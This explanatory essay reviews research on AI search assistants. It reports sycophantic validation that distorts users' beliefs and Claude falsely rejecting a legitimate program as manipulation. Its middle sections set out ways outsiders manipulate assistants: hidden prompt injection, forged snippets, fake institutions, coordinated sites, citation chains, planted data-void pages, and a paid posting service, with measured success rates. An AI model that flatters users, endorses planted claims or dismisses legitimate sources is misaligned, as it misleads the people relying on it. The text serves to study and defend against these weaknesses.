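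Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Google's AI Overviews. They ran the same 11,372 real user queries in seven countries in 2024 and in 243 countries in 2025, which produced 2.8 million search results. Compared with ordinary results, AI Overviews linked more often to the thousand most visited websites, less often to smaller ones, and more often to sources of low credibility. (Both papers also measured political slant.)

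Their other main finding was that AI answers were less varied than search snippets in every subject. They converted each sentence or bullet point of an AI Overview, and each snippet on the results page, into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how far apart the items within each group were on average. To remove differences in writing style, they also had one model paraphrase both kinds of result for a random sample of about a quarter of the queries, and the gap remained.

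The finding is solid but a little less alarming than it sounds, because sentences in a single explanation, even an excellent one, will usually be closer in meaning than snippets from ten unrelated pages. The measure also compares the parts of one answer with each other, so it doesn't show whether two people who ask the same thing get the same answer. The argument about shared errors depends on that.

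Four studies have now compared AI sources with ordinary search, and they don't agree on either question:

| Study | What it compared | AI sources more concentrated? | AI sources more reliable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Estimated visits to news sites, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Aral and colleagues | Links in AI Overviews, 2024–2025 | Yes | No, less |
| Xu and colleagues | Links in AI Overviews, spring 2026 | No, less | Yes |
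| Zhang and colleagues | Links from six AI engines, summer 2025 | No, less | No better |

The studies disagree about reliability partly because they rated sources differently. Aral's team also used Media Bias/Fact Check, but it had rated only about a fifth of the domains in their results, and they combined its "medium" credibility category with "low". A shift from excellent newspapers to mediocre ones would therefore look the same as a shift to conspiracy sites. Xu's team argues that broad categories hide such differences, and used a continuous score from 0 to 1 that covered 60.4% of the links in AI Overviews. Those links averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the first page of results. Half of Xu's queries were about sport, while Aral's came mostly from older collections of general questions. Google may also have improved its choice of sources between the two studies.

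The rating of a single site can also affect how the engines rank. In Zhang's study, Wikipedia accounted for nearly a third of appearances by rated sites, and its score was slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Gemini relied on Wikipedia most and had the lowest credibility of the engines, so anyone who rated Wikipedia higher would rank Gemini differently.

On balance, there seems to be little support for the claim that AI assistants generally send people to worse sources than search does. But all these ratings mainly cover news publishers, not health or finance sites, and a good average doesn't rule out a terrible source for a particular question.

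### When good publishers leave

Publishers can use robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may read a site, to ask AI companies to stay away. Zhou and colleagues used web archives to work out which sites had blocked which assistants, counting blocks on search and retrieval but not on collecting training data. By December 2025, 2,613 of the 8,082 sites had at some point blocked ChatGPT and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, but only 484 had blocked Claude and 271 had blocked Grok.

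Reliable publishers were much more likely to block AI assistants. Sites with high factual ratings made up 54.5% of the sample but 85–97% of the sites that blocked each assistant. Unreliable sites hardly ever blocked them, and a site that wants an assistant to repeat its claims has no reason to. As a result, the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable on average.

The researchers compared sites that blocked Perplexity with sites that hadn't, before and after each block, and estimated that a block cut a site's visits from Perplexity by 46–48%. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the block caused the drop.

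When sites representing another 10% of the traffic in a size group blocked Perplexity, visits to a typical remaining site in that group rose by about 52%. The gain was largest among the biggest sites and close to zero among small ones. When sites were grouped by factual quality instead, the equivalent gain was about 17%. So when a big, reliable newspaper blocks Perplexity, most of the benefit goes to other big publishers and some to other reliable ones, while a small specialist site gains almost nothing.

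This partly protected Perplexity's users. The sites they visited became only modestly less reliable, and were still more reliable than those found through ordinary search. That protection depends on other good publishers staying, though, and leaving has become easier. In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search, and Google plans to offer the option worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). Previously, the settings that kept a page out of AI Overviews also affected how it appeared in search. But sites that opt out will get no visits from Google's AI features, InternetUA reports, so many may stay.

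### The case for a shared assistant

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less harmful than its critics believe. Most of their paper is about hiring, where they argue that a shared algorithm can change who gets a job but can't leave more people unemployed, because the number of jobs is fixed. That argument doesn't apply to advice, since a bad answer can mislead any number of people. They leave medicine to future research.

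In their simulation, companies chose among 1,000 job candidates whose quality they could only estimate. Companies that each used their own estimates hired better people than companies that shared one equally accurate set of estimates. But companies hired best when they pooled their separate estimates into one shared ranking. An assistant that reads many pages does something similar, and could in principle give better advice than most individual advisers. But its sources need to have reached their conclusions separately, because ten pages that copied the same press release provide little more evidence than one.

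The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive is that a shared system may stop exploring. If everyone chooses between two budgeting apps by looking at the same record of past results, and the better app has a few unlucky results early on, nobody picks it again and its record never recovers. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough series of choices, several groups with separate records are more likely to discover which app is better. They add that a little randomness, or a few adventurous users, can largely solve the problem.

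An assistant might likewise keep overlooking a good small website because it has always cited larger ones. Aral's results suggest that this happens, but Xu's suggest otherwise, since 56.2% of the sites in the AI Overviews Xu studied appeared only once in 40 days.

Ordinary search was already highly concentrated. In Zhou's data, the largest fifth of news sites received roughly 95% of the visits from search and a similar share of those from AI platforms, so someone who switches from Google to ChatGPT isn't giving up a million independent sources. Good sources also gain reach when millions share one assistant. If it finds and repeats the drug regulator's warning, people who would never have visited the regulator's website will see it, including those who can't afford a doctor.

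The strongest reply is that a company can protect all its users at once by removing a bad source from its assistant's answers, while nobody could correct a million separate advisers. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that faults are easier to find in one system than in the combined results of many. Some repairs could help several companies, since Zhang's team found that when different engines returned malicious websites for the same query, the sites were often the same. Such sites were rare, making up only 439 of some 125,000 domains.

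A company that can change every answer at once can remove good sources as quickly as bad ones, and users may never find out. In Aral's study, the share of Covid queries that produced an AI Overview rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, and only half of those answers showed any references, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects. Crowe (2026) reports in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady.

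Correcting the assistant helps more the sooner it happens. Suppose the million people in the first example ask their question evenly over 30 days, and the company corrects any error after three days. A bad source then misleads 100,000 people instead of a million. With a 1% chance of error, the average number misled falls from 10,000 to 1,000, a tenth of the average for the independent advisers. But if the size of the audience attracts enough manipulation to raise the chance of error to 10%, the average returns to 10,000. If, in addition, nobody notices the error within the 30 days, the average reaches 100,000.

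## How can outsiders change what an assistant says?

Assistants read the open web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to change their answers. Source manipulation means publishing or altering content so that an assistant will repeat the message its author wants to spread. It requires no access to the model or the company that runs it. A supplement seller who profits from reaching a larger audience could try it with one or more websites.

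Many people try to influence assistants honestly. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web content so that AI assistants will find, cite and repeat it. A hospital does GEO in its readers' interest when it moves its warning about kidney patients to the top of a page. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied which pages ChatGPT picks. They gave it 282 hard research questions, logged the pages it retrieved and cited, and scored the pages for 15 features. Pages with accurate technical terms had 2.26 times the odds of retrieval, and pages with statistics near the top had 2.11 times the odds. Pages with keyword stuffing, which means repeating search terms unnaturally often, had almost two-thirds lower odds of retrieval. Pages with an authoritative tone were less likely to be cited.

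That's mostly good news, since it favours pages with evidence over pages that merely sound confident. But the researchers scored whether a page contained statistics, not whether they were true, and figures are easier to invent than to find. Honest GEO can look the same on the page as deceptive GEO, which makes up facts, authors or institutions.

Outsiders can also try to poison a model's training data, but that is slower, and the developer can filter the text beforehand.

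### What a manipulator can forge

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts manipulation by which part of the evidence it falsifies. Suppose a seller wants assistants to recommend a worthless supplement for blood pressure.

A supplement seller could hide text in the code of a web page, where an assistant can read it but a browser doesn't display it. A visitor would see a sensible article about blood pressure, while the assistant would also receive an advertisement for the supplement. If the hidden text gives the assistant instructions, this is called indirect prompt injection. The text can also make a false claim, such as reporting the result of a trial that never took place.

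A seller can also write a search snippet that doesn't match its page. Search engines may take the snippet from a description supplied by the page's owner, so the seller can rank the supplement first in that description even if the page never mentions it. This works only if the assistant relies on the snippet without comparing it with the page.

The seller can also try to influence the assistant without hidden text, by inventing a medical journal or research centre with a plausible web address, impressive staff and an academic layout, and publishing its endorsement of the supplement.

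To create false agreement, a supplement seller sets up several sites that look unrelated, such as a research body, a news site and a forum. Each recommends the supplement without mentioning the others, so the recommendations seem independent. In a citation chain, the sites refer to one another. An invented institute reports a finding, a review site cites the institute, and a forum post cites both, so one made-up result seems to have three sources.

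### The SearchGEO experiment

Chen and colleagues built a test called SearchGEO to compare these methods. It has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, on subjects such as supplements for diabetes, index funds, tenants' rights and password managers. For each question, they saved real Google results and created false pages promoting an invented brand. They ran each question seven times on each of 13 models, once with clean results and once with each of six manipulations (counting hidden instructions and hidden false facts separately). That makes 308 cases per model, 264 of them with false pages. They did not publish the false pages on the web.

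The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the assistant endorses the manipulator's claim, meaning that it presents the claim from a retrieved page as its own advice. A separate run of GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers and counted a recommendation as an endorsement even if the assistant added "consult your doctor". In 572 runs with no false pages in the results, no model recommended an invented brand, so the false pages must have caused the endorsements.

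The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, across all 13 models.

| What the manipulator forges | Finance | Health | Law | Consumer technology | All fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Hidden false facts | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Snippet | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| False institution | 2.1 | 7.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 14.2 |
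| False agreement | 10.5 | 8.4 | 42.0 | 38.5 | 24.8 |
| Citation chain | 18.2 | 23.1 | 42.0 | 65.7 | 37.2 |
| Average | 5.3 | 6.9 | 19.4 | 22.0 | 13.4 |

Hidden instructions worked twice in 572 attempts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which has taught models to recognise and refuse orders from web pages. But a model that refuses a page's orders can still accept its false claims. On Gemini 3 Flash, the weakest model in the test, false facts succeeded 18.2% of the time, compared with 2.3% for instructions hidden in the same places. A prompt warning the model about suspicious sources lowered success rates but didn't solve the problem.

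Models differed almost as much as methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed an invented brand, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. Chen and colleagues worry that people on cheaper plans get less protection as well as less capability. Anthropic's models fit that pattern, since the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 12.5% of cases. But GPT-5.4-mini is a small model too, and Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 21.2%, so price seems a poor guide. (All 13 models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.)

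The two best models seem to have resisted for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that some sources looked coordinated and based its answers on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average, which suggests it relied mainly on what it had already learned. That defence works well for familiar subjects but poorly for new ones.

A smaller test used add-ons for AI agents, a kind of software too new to be well covered in a model's training data. When three false sites backed the same invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But in 8 of 10 cases with results nobody had tampered with, Claude rejected OpenClaw, a real program, or its add-ons. This error is called false rejection: the assistant dismisses a legitimate source or product as suspected manipulation. Someone asking about a genuine new drug could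 plausibly run into either planted misinformation or false rejection.

The lower rates for health and finance are encouraging, though they come from only 11 questions per field. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the rates are lower. Models may have learned more about standard treatments and ordinary funds than about small legal services. Some models also did worse than the average, with Gemini 3 Flash endorsing the brand in 19.7% of health cases and 24.2% of finance cases.

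Counting only endorsements also misses answers that shifted partway towards the manipulator's goal. The team compared each answer with the same model's clean answer and scored the shift on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. In 183 cases the assistant didn't endorse the brand, but its answer still shifted by at least 0.3. Finance had 75 of these partial shifts and only 45 endorsements, while health had 56 partial shifts and 59 endorsements. When both are counted, the false pages moved about 14% of finance answers, 13% of health answers, 21% of legal answers and 27% of technology answers, so the fields look less different than they do on endorsements alone. Some of the partial shifts are probably chance, because even hidden instructions, which hardly ever worked, seemed to produce them in 2.5% of failed attempts.

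### Why three sites persuade and three copies don't

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of false pages that Gemini 3 Flash saw. With false agreement, one page succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Three copies of the same false institution worked about as well as one. Whether the false pages came at the top, middle or bottom of the results made no significant difference.

It is reasonable to trust a claim more when several sites make it independently. Suppose a reader thinks a supplement has a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9, and that an honest site is three times as likely to recommend it if it works than if it doesn't. One recommendation raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Three independent recommendations multiply the original odds by 27, raising them to 27 to 9, or 75%. Three copies of one recommendation count only once, so the chance stays at 25%.

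Nobody has shown that language models do this arithmetic, but Gemini's answers changed roughly as if it did. The reasoning is sound if the sites are as independent as they seem, meaning that each reached the claim separately instead of copying it from one origin. Here the manipulator fakes that independence. If one seller wrote all three pages, together they deserve no more weight than one page, and probably less.

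A citation chain persuaded at least as well as false agreement on all ten models outside the Gemini family, although by the same logic it should have done worse, because its references openly lead back to a single institute. Most models apparently treat a citation as extra support, not as a sign of a shared origin. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models are also more likely to endorse an unfamiliar brand when an authority supports it, and the invented institute serves as that authority.

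### Getting a false page into the results

SearchGEO doesn't test whether a manipulator can get false pages to rank above honest ones, which may be the hardest part. In every manipulated case, the first search returned the false pages at the top. The results therefore show how often manipulation works once the false pages have reached the assistant. If false agreement succeeds 24.8% of the time but the false pages appear in only one in ten relevant searches, the overall rate is about 2.5%. The brands were also new, so there were no honest pages with warnings about them.

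Guerra and colleagues tested whether AI assistants would use newly planted pages on the real web. They invented 56 harmless subjects, such as a safety study claiming that small aircraft should be red, and published one page about each. Then they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about these subjects. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always as a citation. The figure was 42.3% for pages that were on an established site or that the researchers had submitted to Google. These two figures imply that the other pages, which search engines had to find on their own, almost never appeared.

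Sceptical questions made little difference. When an assistant used or cited a planted page, it added a warning only 26.8% of the time. The planted pages filled deliberate data voids, though, where no honest pages competed with them. One page tied to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, appeared in only 11.1% of answers.

The researchers behind *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* compared different kinds of subject. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on sites where ordinary people can post, then questioned ten assistants for a week. Eight of them cited an article about a made-up concept. Once an assistant had cited one of the articles, later answers cited them and repeated their distinctive claims at these rates:

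| Subject | Answers citing the articles | Answers repeating a planted claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a topic already widely discussed | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The rates exclude the days before the first citation and any assistant that never cited the articles. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted claim. For the invented product, the assistants often linked to the articles without adopting their claims. A seller who pays for citations may therefore have far less influence than the number of links suggests.

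The choice of site mattered more than the number of articles. One article on a site that an assistant already favoured did better than more than 20 on less favoured sites, and 40 posts on the researchers' own blog got no citations in a week. Some of the favoured sites are easy to post on. Of 22 publishing platforms the researchers tried, opening an account and posting were fairly easy on 15.

Companies already sell this service. The researchers paid one of them $14 to promote a made-up research topic, and it published 13 posts on five platforms. The first posts appeared in less than half an hour, and within an hour one assistant had cited a post and repeated the planted phrases. The supplement seller could recover the $14 by selling one $20 bottle. But this was one purchase on a subject nobody else had written about, so it is weak evidence of what $14 would achieve against thousands of existing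 pages on blood pressure.

### The dispute over Russian "grooming"

Governments can use the same methods as sellers. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, which critics think may be seeding the web to mislead chatbots, a practice called "LLM grooming". The network consists of about 150 websites that do no reporting of their own and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

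In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Its later audits covered false news claims in general. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) put the rate at 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put it at more than 28% in January 2026. Part of the rise in 2025 may come from chatbots repeating false claims in reply to questions they used to decline. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that most of them declined news and politics questions in 2024.

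The Harvard Misinformation Review study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a far lower rate of 5%. Its researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with those that flagged it as disinformation.

The last criticism is the most serious, because an assistant that identifies a claim as Russian disinformation has answered correctly. NewsGuard also asks about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. That is a reasonable stress test, but the average across the three can't show how often ordinary people get false answers. The Harvard study can't show this either, because it used 13 prompts, all run on a single day.

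A newer test, which NewsGuard ran with the American broadcaster NPR, falls between the two. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the testers asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran in July 2026. None of the prompts tried to get around safeguards, and NPR published its scoring rules. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The other answers included muddled ones as well as complete failures, so the chatbots repeated the false stories outright less than 25% of the time.

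NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, counting a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often, although Google's usually debunked the story and Bing's usually didn't. Google objected that such questions are rare. That's probably true, which is a good reason not to treat any of these percentages as the risk in normal use.

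In one of the failures, Meta AI said that the French magazine Le Point had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. Le Point had published no such story, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation.

Researchers also dispute why assistants repeat such claims. The Harvard researchers favour data voids over grooming because successful grooming should have affected every kind of prompt, yet none of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Three prompts is a small comparison group, and nearly all the citations came from one assistant, Microsoft's Copilot. The citations are also weak evidence about training data. An assistant links to a page because it has just retrieved it, so a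 model that had learned Pravda's claims in training could repeat them without a link.

People also use "grooming" to mean different things. The Harvard researchers mainly test the idea that Russia is corrupting training data, but NewsGuard accused the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes that accusation under a headline about training data. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) describes grooming as hostile states targeting data voids. Under that definition the two explanations are compatible, and Riddle, a publication about Russia, also argues that the findings don't contradict each other.

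The network's intentions are hard to prove from outside. The Harvard researchers note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets. Some propaganda also reaches assistants without anyone aiming it at them. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, describes how stories from a Russian operation called Storm-1516 spread through so many sites that they eventually appear in search results.

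The measured effect of the Pravda network's articles is small. Only four of the 416 answers in the Harvard study used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the other 30 that cited the network, about a third presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives them more credit than they deserve. Guerra and colleagues got material into 31% of answers with a single page per subject. The comparison is rough because their subjects were invented and most of Pravda's weren't, but it suggests that choosing a subject with no competing pages is more effective than publishing a huge number of pages.

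There is better evidence that states influence training data by controlling the press at home. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models about China's government in Chinese and in English, and got more favourable answers in Chinese. They found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. The developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda network from their training data and filtered other Russian-language material by topic. A developer can easily block 150 websites, but can't block most of what people have published in a language and still teach a model to write it.

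### Pages that AI wrote

AI has made false pages cheaper to produce. *Synthetic Sources?*, a May 2026 audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to four assistants. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages that the researchers could read. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

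Pangram classified 16.3% of the pages cited on health as AI-written, compared with 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers counted unreadable pages as human-written and Pangram misses some AI-written text. It made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts that the researchers had prepared, but it missed 31.4% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

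The 16% figure doesn't measure manipulation, because an AI-written page can be accurate and its author may have no wish to manipulate anyone. Some of the flagged pages were on government websites and in an American government archive of medical papers, where the author may have used AI to edit a sound article. Most of the flagged pages came from sites that assistants seldom cite, and the 25 most cited sites accounted for only 2.9% of them. These pages are hard to check because no reviewer can keep track of thousands of sites that each appear once or twice.

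The audit matters for manipulation mainly because AI-written pages that look like independent sources may not be. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to draft all 528 false sources in SearchGEO, then had people remove repeated phrases, clustered dates and other signs of a common author. A seller who wants three sites that seem to have different authors no longer has to hire three writers. Agreement between AI-written pages can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive, because separate publishers who ask the same model about a supplement may all publish the same mistake.

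## Do people notice when the answer is wrong?

In experiments, people mostly don't notice when an assistant's answer is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer. To avoid it, someone who asks about taking a supplement with blood pressure pills has to doubt the answer, open a source, judge whether it is reliable and, if it isn't, find a better one. If half of the users who reached each step completed it, only one in sixteen would complete all four.

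### Doubting the answer

People seem to be slightly warier of AI search than of ordinary search. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 American adults online, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, though the sample had too few people over 65. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. One group knew that AI had written the answers, and another saw the same words laid out as ordinary search results. Both groups rated each answer on five qualities, such as accuracy and bias, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

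People trusted the two versions practically equally. The ordinary version scored 0.043 points higher, which is less than 1% of the scale's range, and the difference failed one of the researchers' robustness checks. People were a little less willing to share the AI version with a friend (by 0.141 points), and that result held up.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether people come to doubt an assistant that keeps getting things wrong. Psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and to be as persuasive as it could. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the condition. In the fifth,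 it argued against the student's own answer to a question they had felt unsure about. The researchers gave students the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment, but gave no feedback in the second. The table shows the share of students who adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Feedback after each conversation | Model had been always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
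| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer (123 students) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| None (128 students) | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Students who got no feedback followed a model that had misled them four times just as readily as one that had been right four times, even though they rated the misleading model as making more mistakes. Students who got feedback knew that the model was often wrong but couldn't tell why. They thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them.

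In a third experiment, with 420 students, the model had the harder task of talking students out of a correct answer that they were, on average, 95% sure of. Without feedback, the always-wrong model still succeeded 48% of the time.

These students weren't allowed to look anything up, and the model was trying to win an argument, which a commercial assistant normally isn't. Both probably made the students look more gullible than they would be at home. But few people at home see the correct answer a minute later. Someone who takes hawthorn with amlodipine may feel fine for weeks and then not connect a dizzy spell to the combination.

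### Opening a source

Few people open the sources behind an AI answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed 68,879 different Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. When the results page had an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

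The data don't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google shows summaries more often for questions, many of which can be answered in a sentence. But the randomised experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found a 38% drop in clicks, and Pew Research Center's figures amount to a 47% drop, so the summaries probably caused much of the difference. The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because Pew counted only the first three links in each summary.

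A missing click is also not always a failure to check. The figures cover searches of all kinds, and people may well be more careful about their pills than about a film's release date. Most people in the FCA survey said they compared an AI's financial suggestions with other information, but the survey did not track whether they did.

In a March 2026 experiment, reported in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues asked 917 people in Britain and the United States nine questions each about news events and the Olympics. Everyone could watch YouTube videos that contained the answers. Some had videos of under a minute, and others had videos of one to five minutes. Two-thirds of the groups could also ask an assistant based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For one set of these participants, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds and then,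 without warning, gave plausible false answers in the third.

In that last round, participants answered 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about long ones without watching the relevant part. Only around 20% of these answers were correct. That was 29 points (short videos) and 32 points (long videos) below people who had no assistant and hadn't watched either, so the false answers were worse than no help. Among those who did watch, accuracy fell by only 9 points (short videos) and 5 points (long videos). Participants chose whether to watch, so some of that difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

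Participants' confidence didn't fall with their accuracy, averaging about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none. A minority apparently sensed a problem, because the share who asked the assistant and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. The participants were paid online workers with a reason to finish quickly, but many people looking something up on a phone are also in a hurry.

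### Judging the source and finding another

Li and Aral also found that adding references to an AI answer raised the trust score by 0.091 points. When they replaced one link per answer with a broken link or an irrelevant page, trust fell by only 0.021 points, which could easily be chance. They had to leave two of the nine questions out of this comparison because Google's original answers were faulty. The answer about fighting inflation included advice on fighting deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article about deflation.

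The study is well known for showing that people trust AI more when it gives references, even false ones, but the increase was only 0.091 points, or 1.5% of the scale's range. Its more useful finding is that bad links barely reduced trust. The researchers changed only the links, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed a false claim in the answers.

A broken link is also easy to notice. But if a supplement seller has planted a page that supports the answer, the link will work, and readers would discover the problem only by checking a second, independent source.

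*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) found that hardly anyone looked for wrong answers. In the study, 90 Americans compared pairs of SUVs and picked the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. The AI group took about half as long (1.6 minutes per choice instead of 3.4) and liked the experience much more. On the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate.

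The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, because the model tended to give its cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group.

Even the 47% overstates how well people noticed errors. Of the 51 people using the AI tool, 30 asked a single question. The model gave 23 of them a wrong answer and seven a correct one, and all 30 chose accordingly. Among those who asked more questions, choices were also as accurate as the answers they received, and nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again. The people who chose correctly had been lucky or had worded their questions better, and nobody had caught the error. Afterwards, the AI group rated their tool as reliable as the search group rated theirs.

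The search group did well because they had to open web pages to compare the cars, and many found a page that listed both. They checked as part of the task, without first having to suspect an error. Drug interactions may not be as easy to look up as cargo space.

### When the assistant agrees with the user

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, makes it harder for them to notice a wrong answer. An adviser's agreement is evidence that a belief is right only if the adviser would have disagreed with a wrong one.

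Suppose someone is 60% sure that a supplement is safe, which is odds of 3 to 2. They ask an adviser who is right 80% of the time, both when a supplement is safe and when it isn't, and the adviser says it is safe. That multiplies the odds by four, to 6 to 1, or about 86%. An assistant that agrees with everyone adds no evidence, so the chance is still 60%. But a user who mistakes it for an honest adviser will feel 86% sure and have less reason to check a source. Asking "are you sure?" doesn't help much if the assistant also gives way whenever someone objects.

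Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading students. This is a correlation, so the model may have flattered students who were already changing their minds.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) is the largest study of real conversations, covering about 1.5 million chats with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on three dangers: that the chat could distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user was handing moral judgements to the AI, and that they were handing it personal decisions or actions.

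Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300 according to Anthropic. The other two dangers were rarer, but each reached the severe level in more than one conversation in 10,000. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases across all three dangers was about 5% for health and wellness and 8% for relationships, but below 1% for software development.

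Those figures measure potential harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, or about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money.

The share of users who are misled is probably higher than one in 2,000. Someone who reads that a supplement is safe, believes it and closes the chat leaves no sign there of having been misled, and Sharma and colleagues call their figures a likely lower bound. The ratings are also rough. The model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match.

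The study adds evidence of how beliefs become distorted. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, followed by precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. Outright invention was rare. Typically, a user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user based further claims on it.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret got a lower share than average. People objected when they realised that something had gone wrong, but those who had adopted a false belief would not have known it was false.

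This is awkward for companies that use such ratings in training. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage the harmful kind of reply.

### What makes people check more

Warnings can make people more accurate. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted figures in red when the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less. Accuracy on the difficult pair of cars rose from 26% without highlighting to 53% with red alone, and to 58% when green also marked high-confidence figures. Many people who saw red asked a follow-up question, which almost nobody did without it.

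Li and Aral tested a similar approach, with less encouraging results. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, even though some of it was green, which meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere. People also spent about five seconds less on each answer. But the researchers had removed the references from the highlighted answers, so readers had a reason to doubt them but no source to check. A general explanation of how AI search works, including its limitations, had no effect on average.

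The red highlighting also had an advantage it wouldn't have against a manipulator, because the researchers had set up the task so that the model's confidence was low when it was wrong. A model that copies a false claim from a planted page may have high confidence in the copied words, and the claim would then be highlighted in green.

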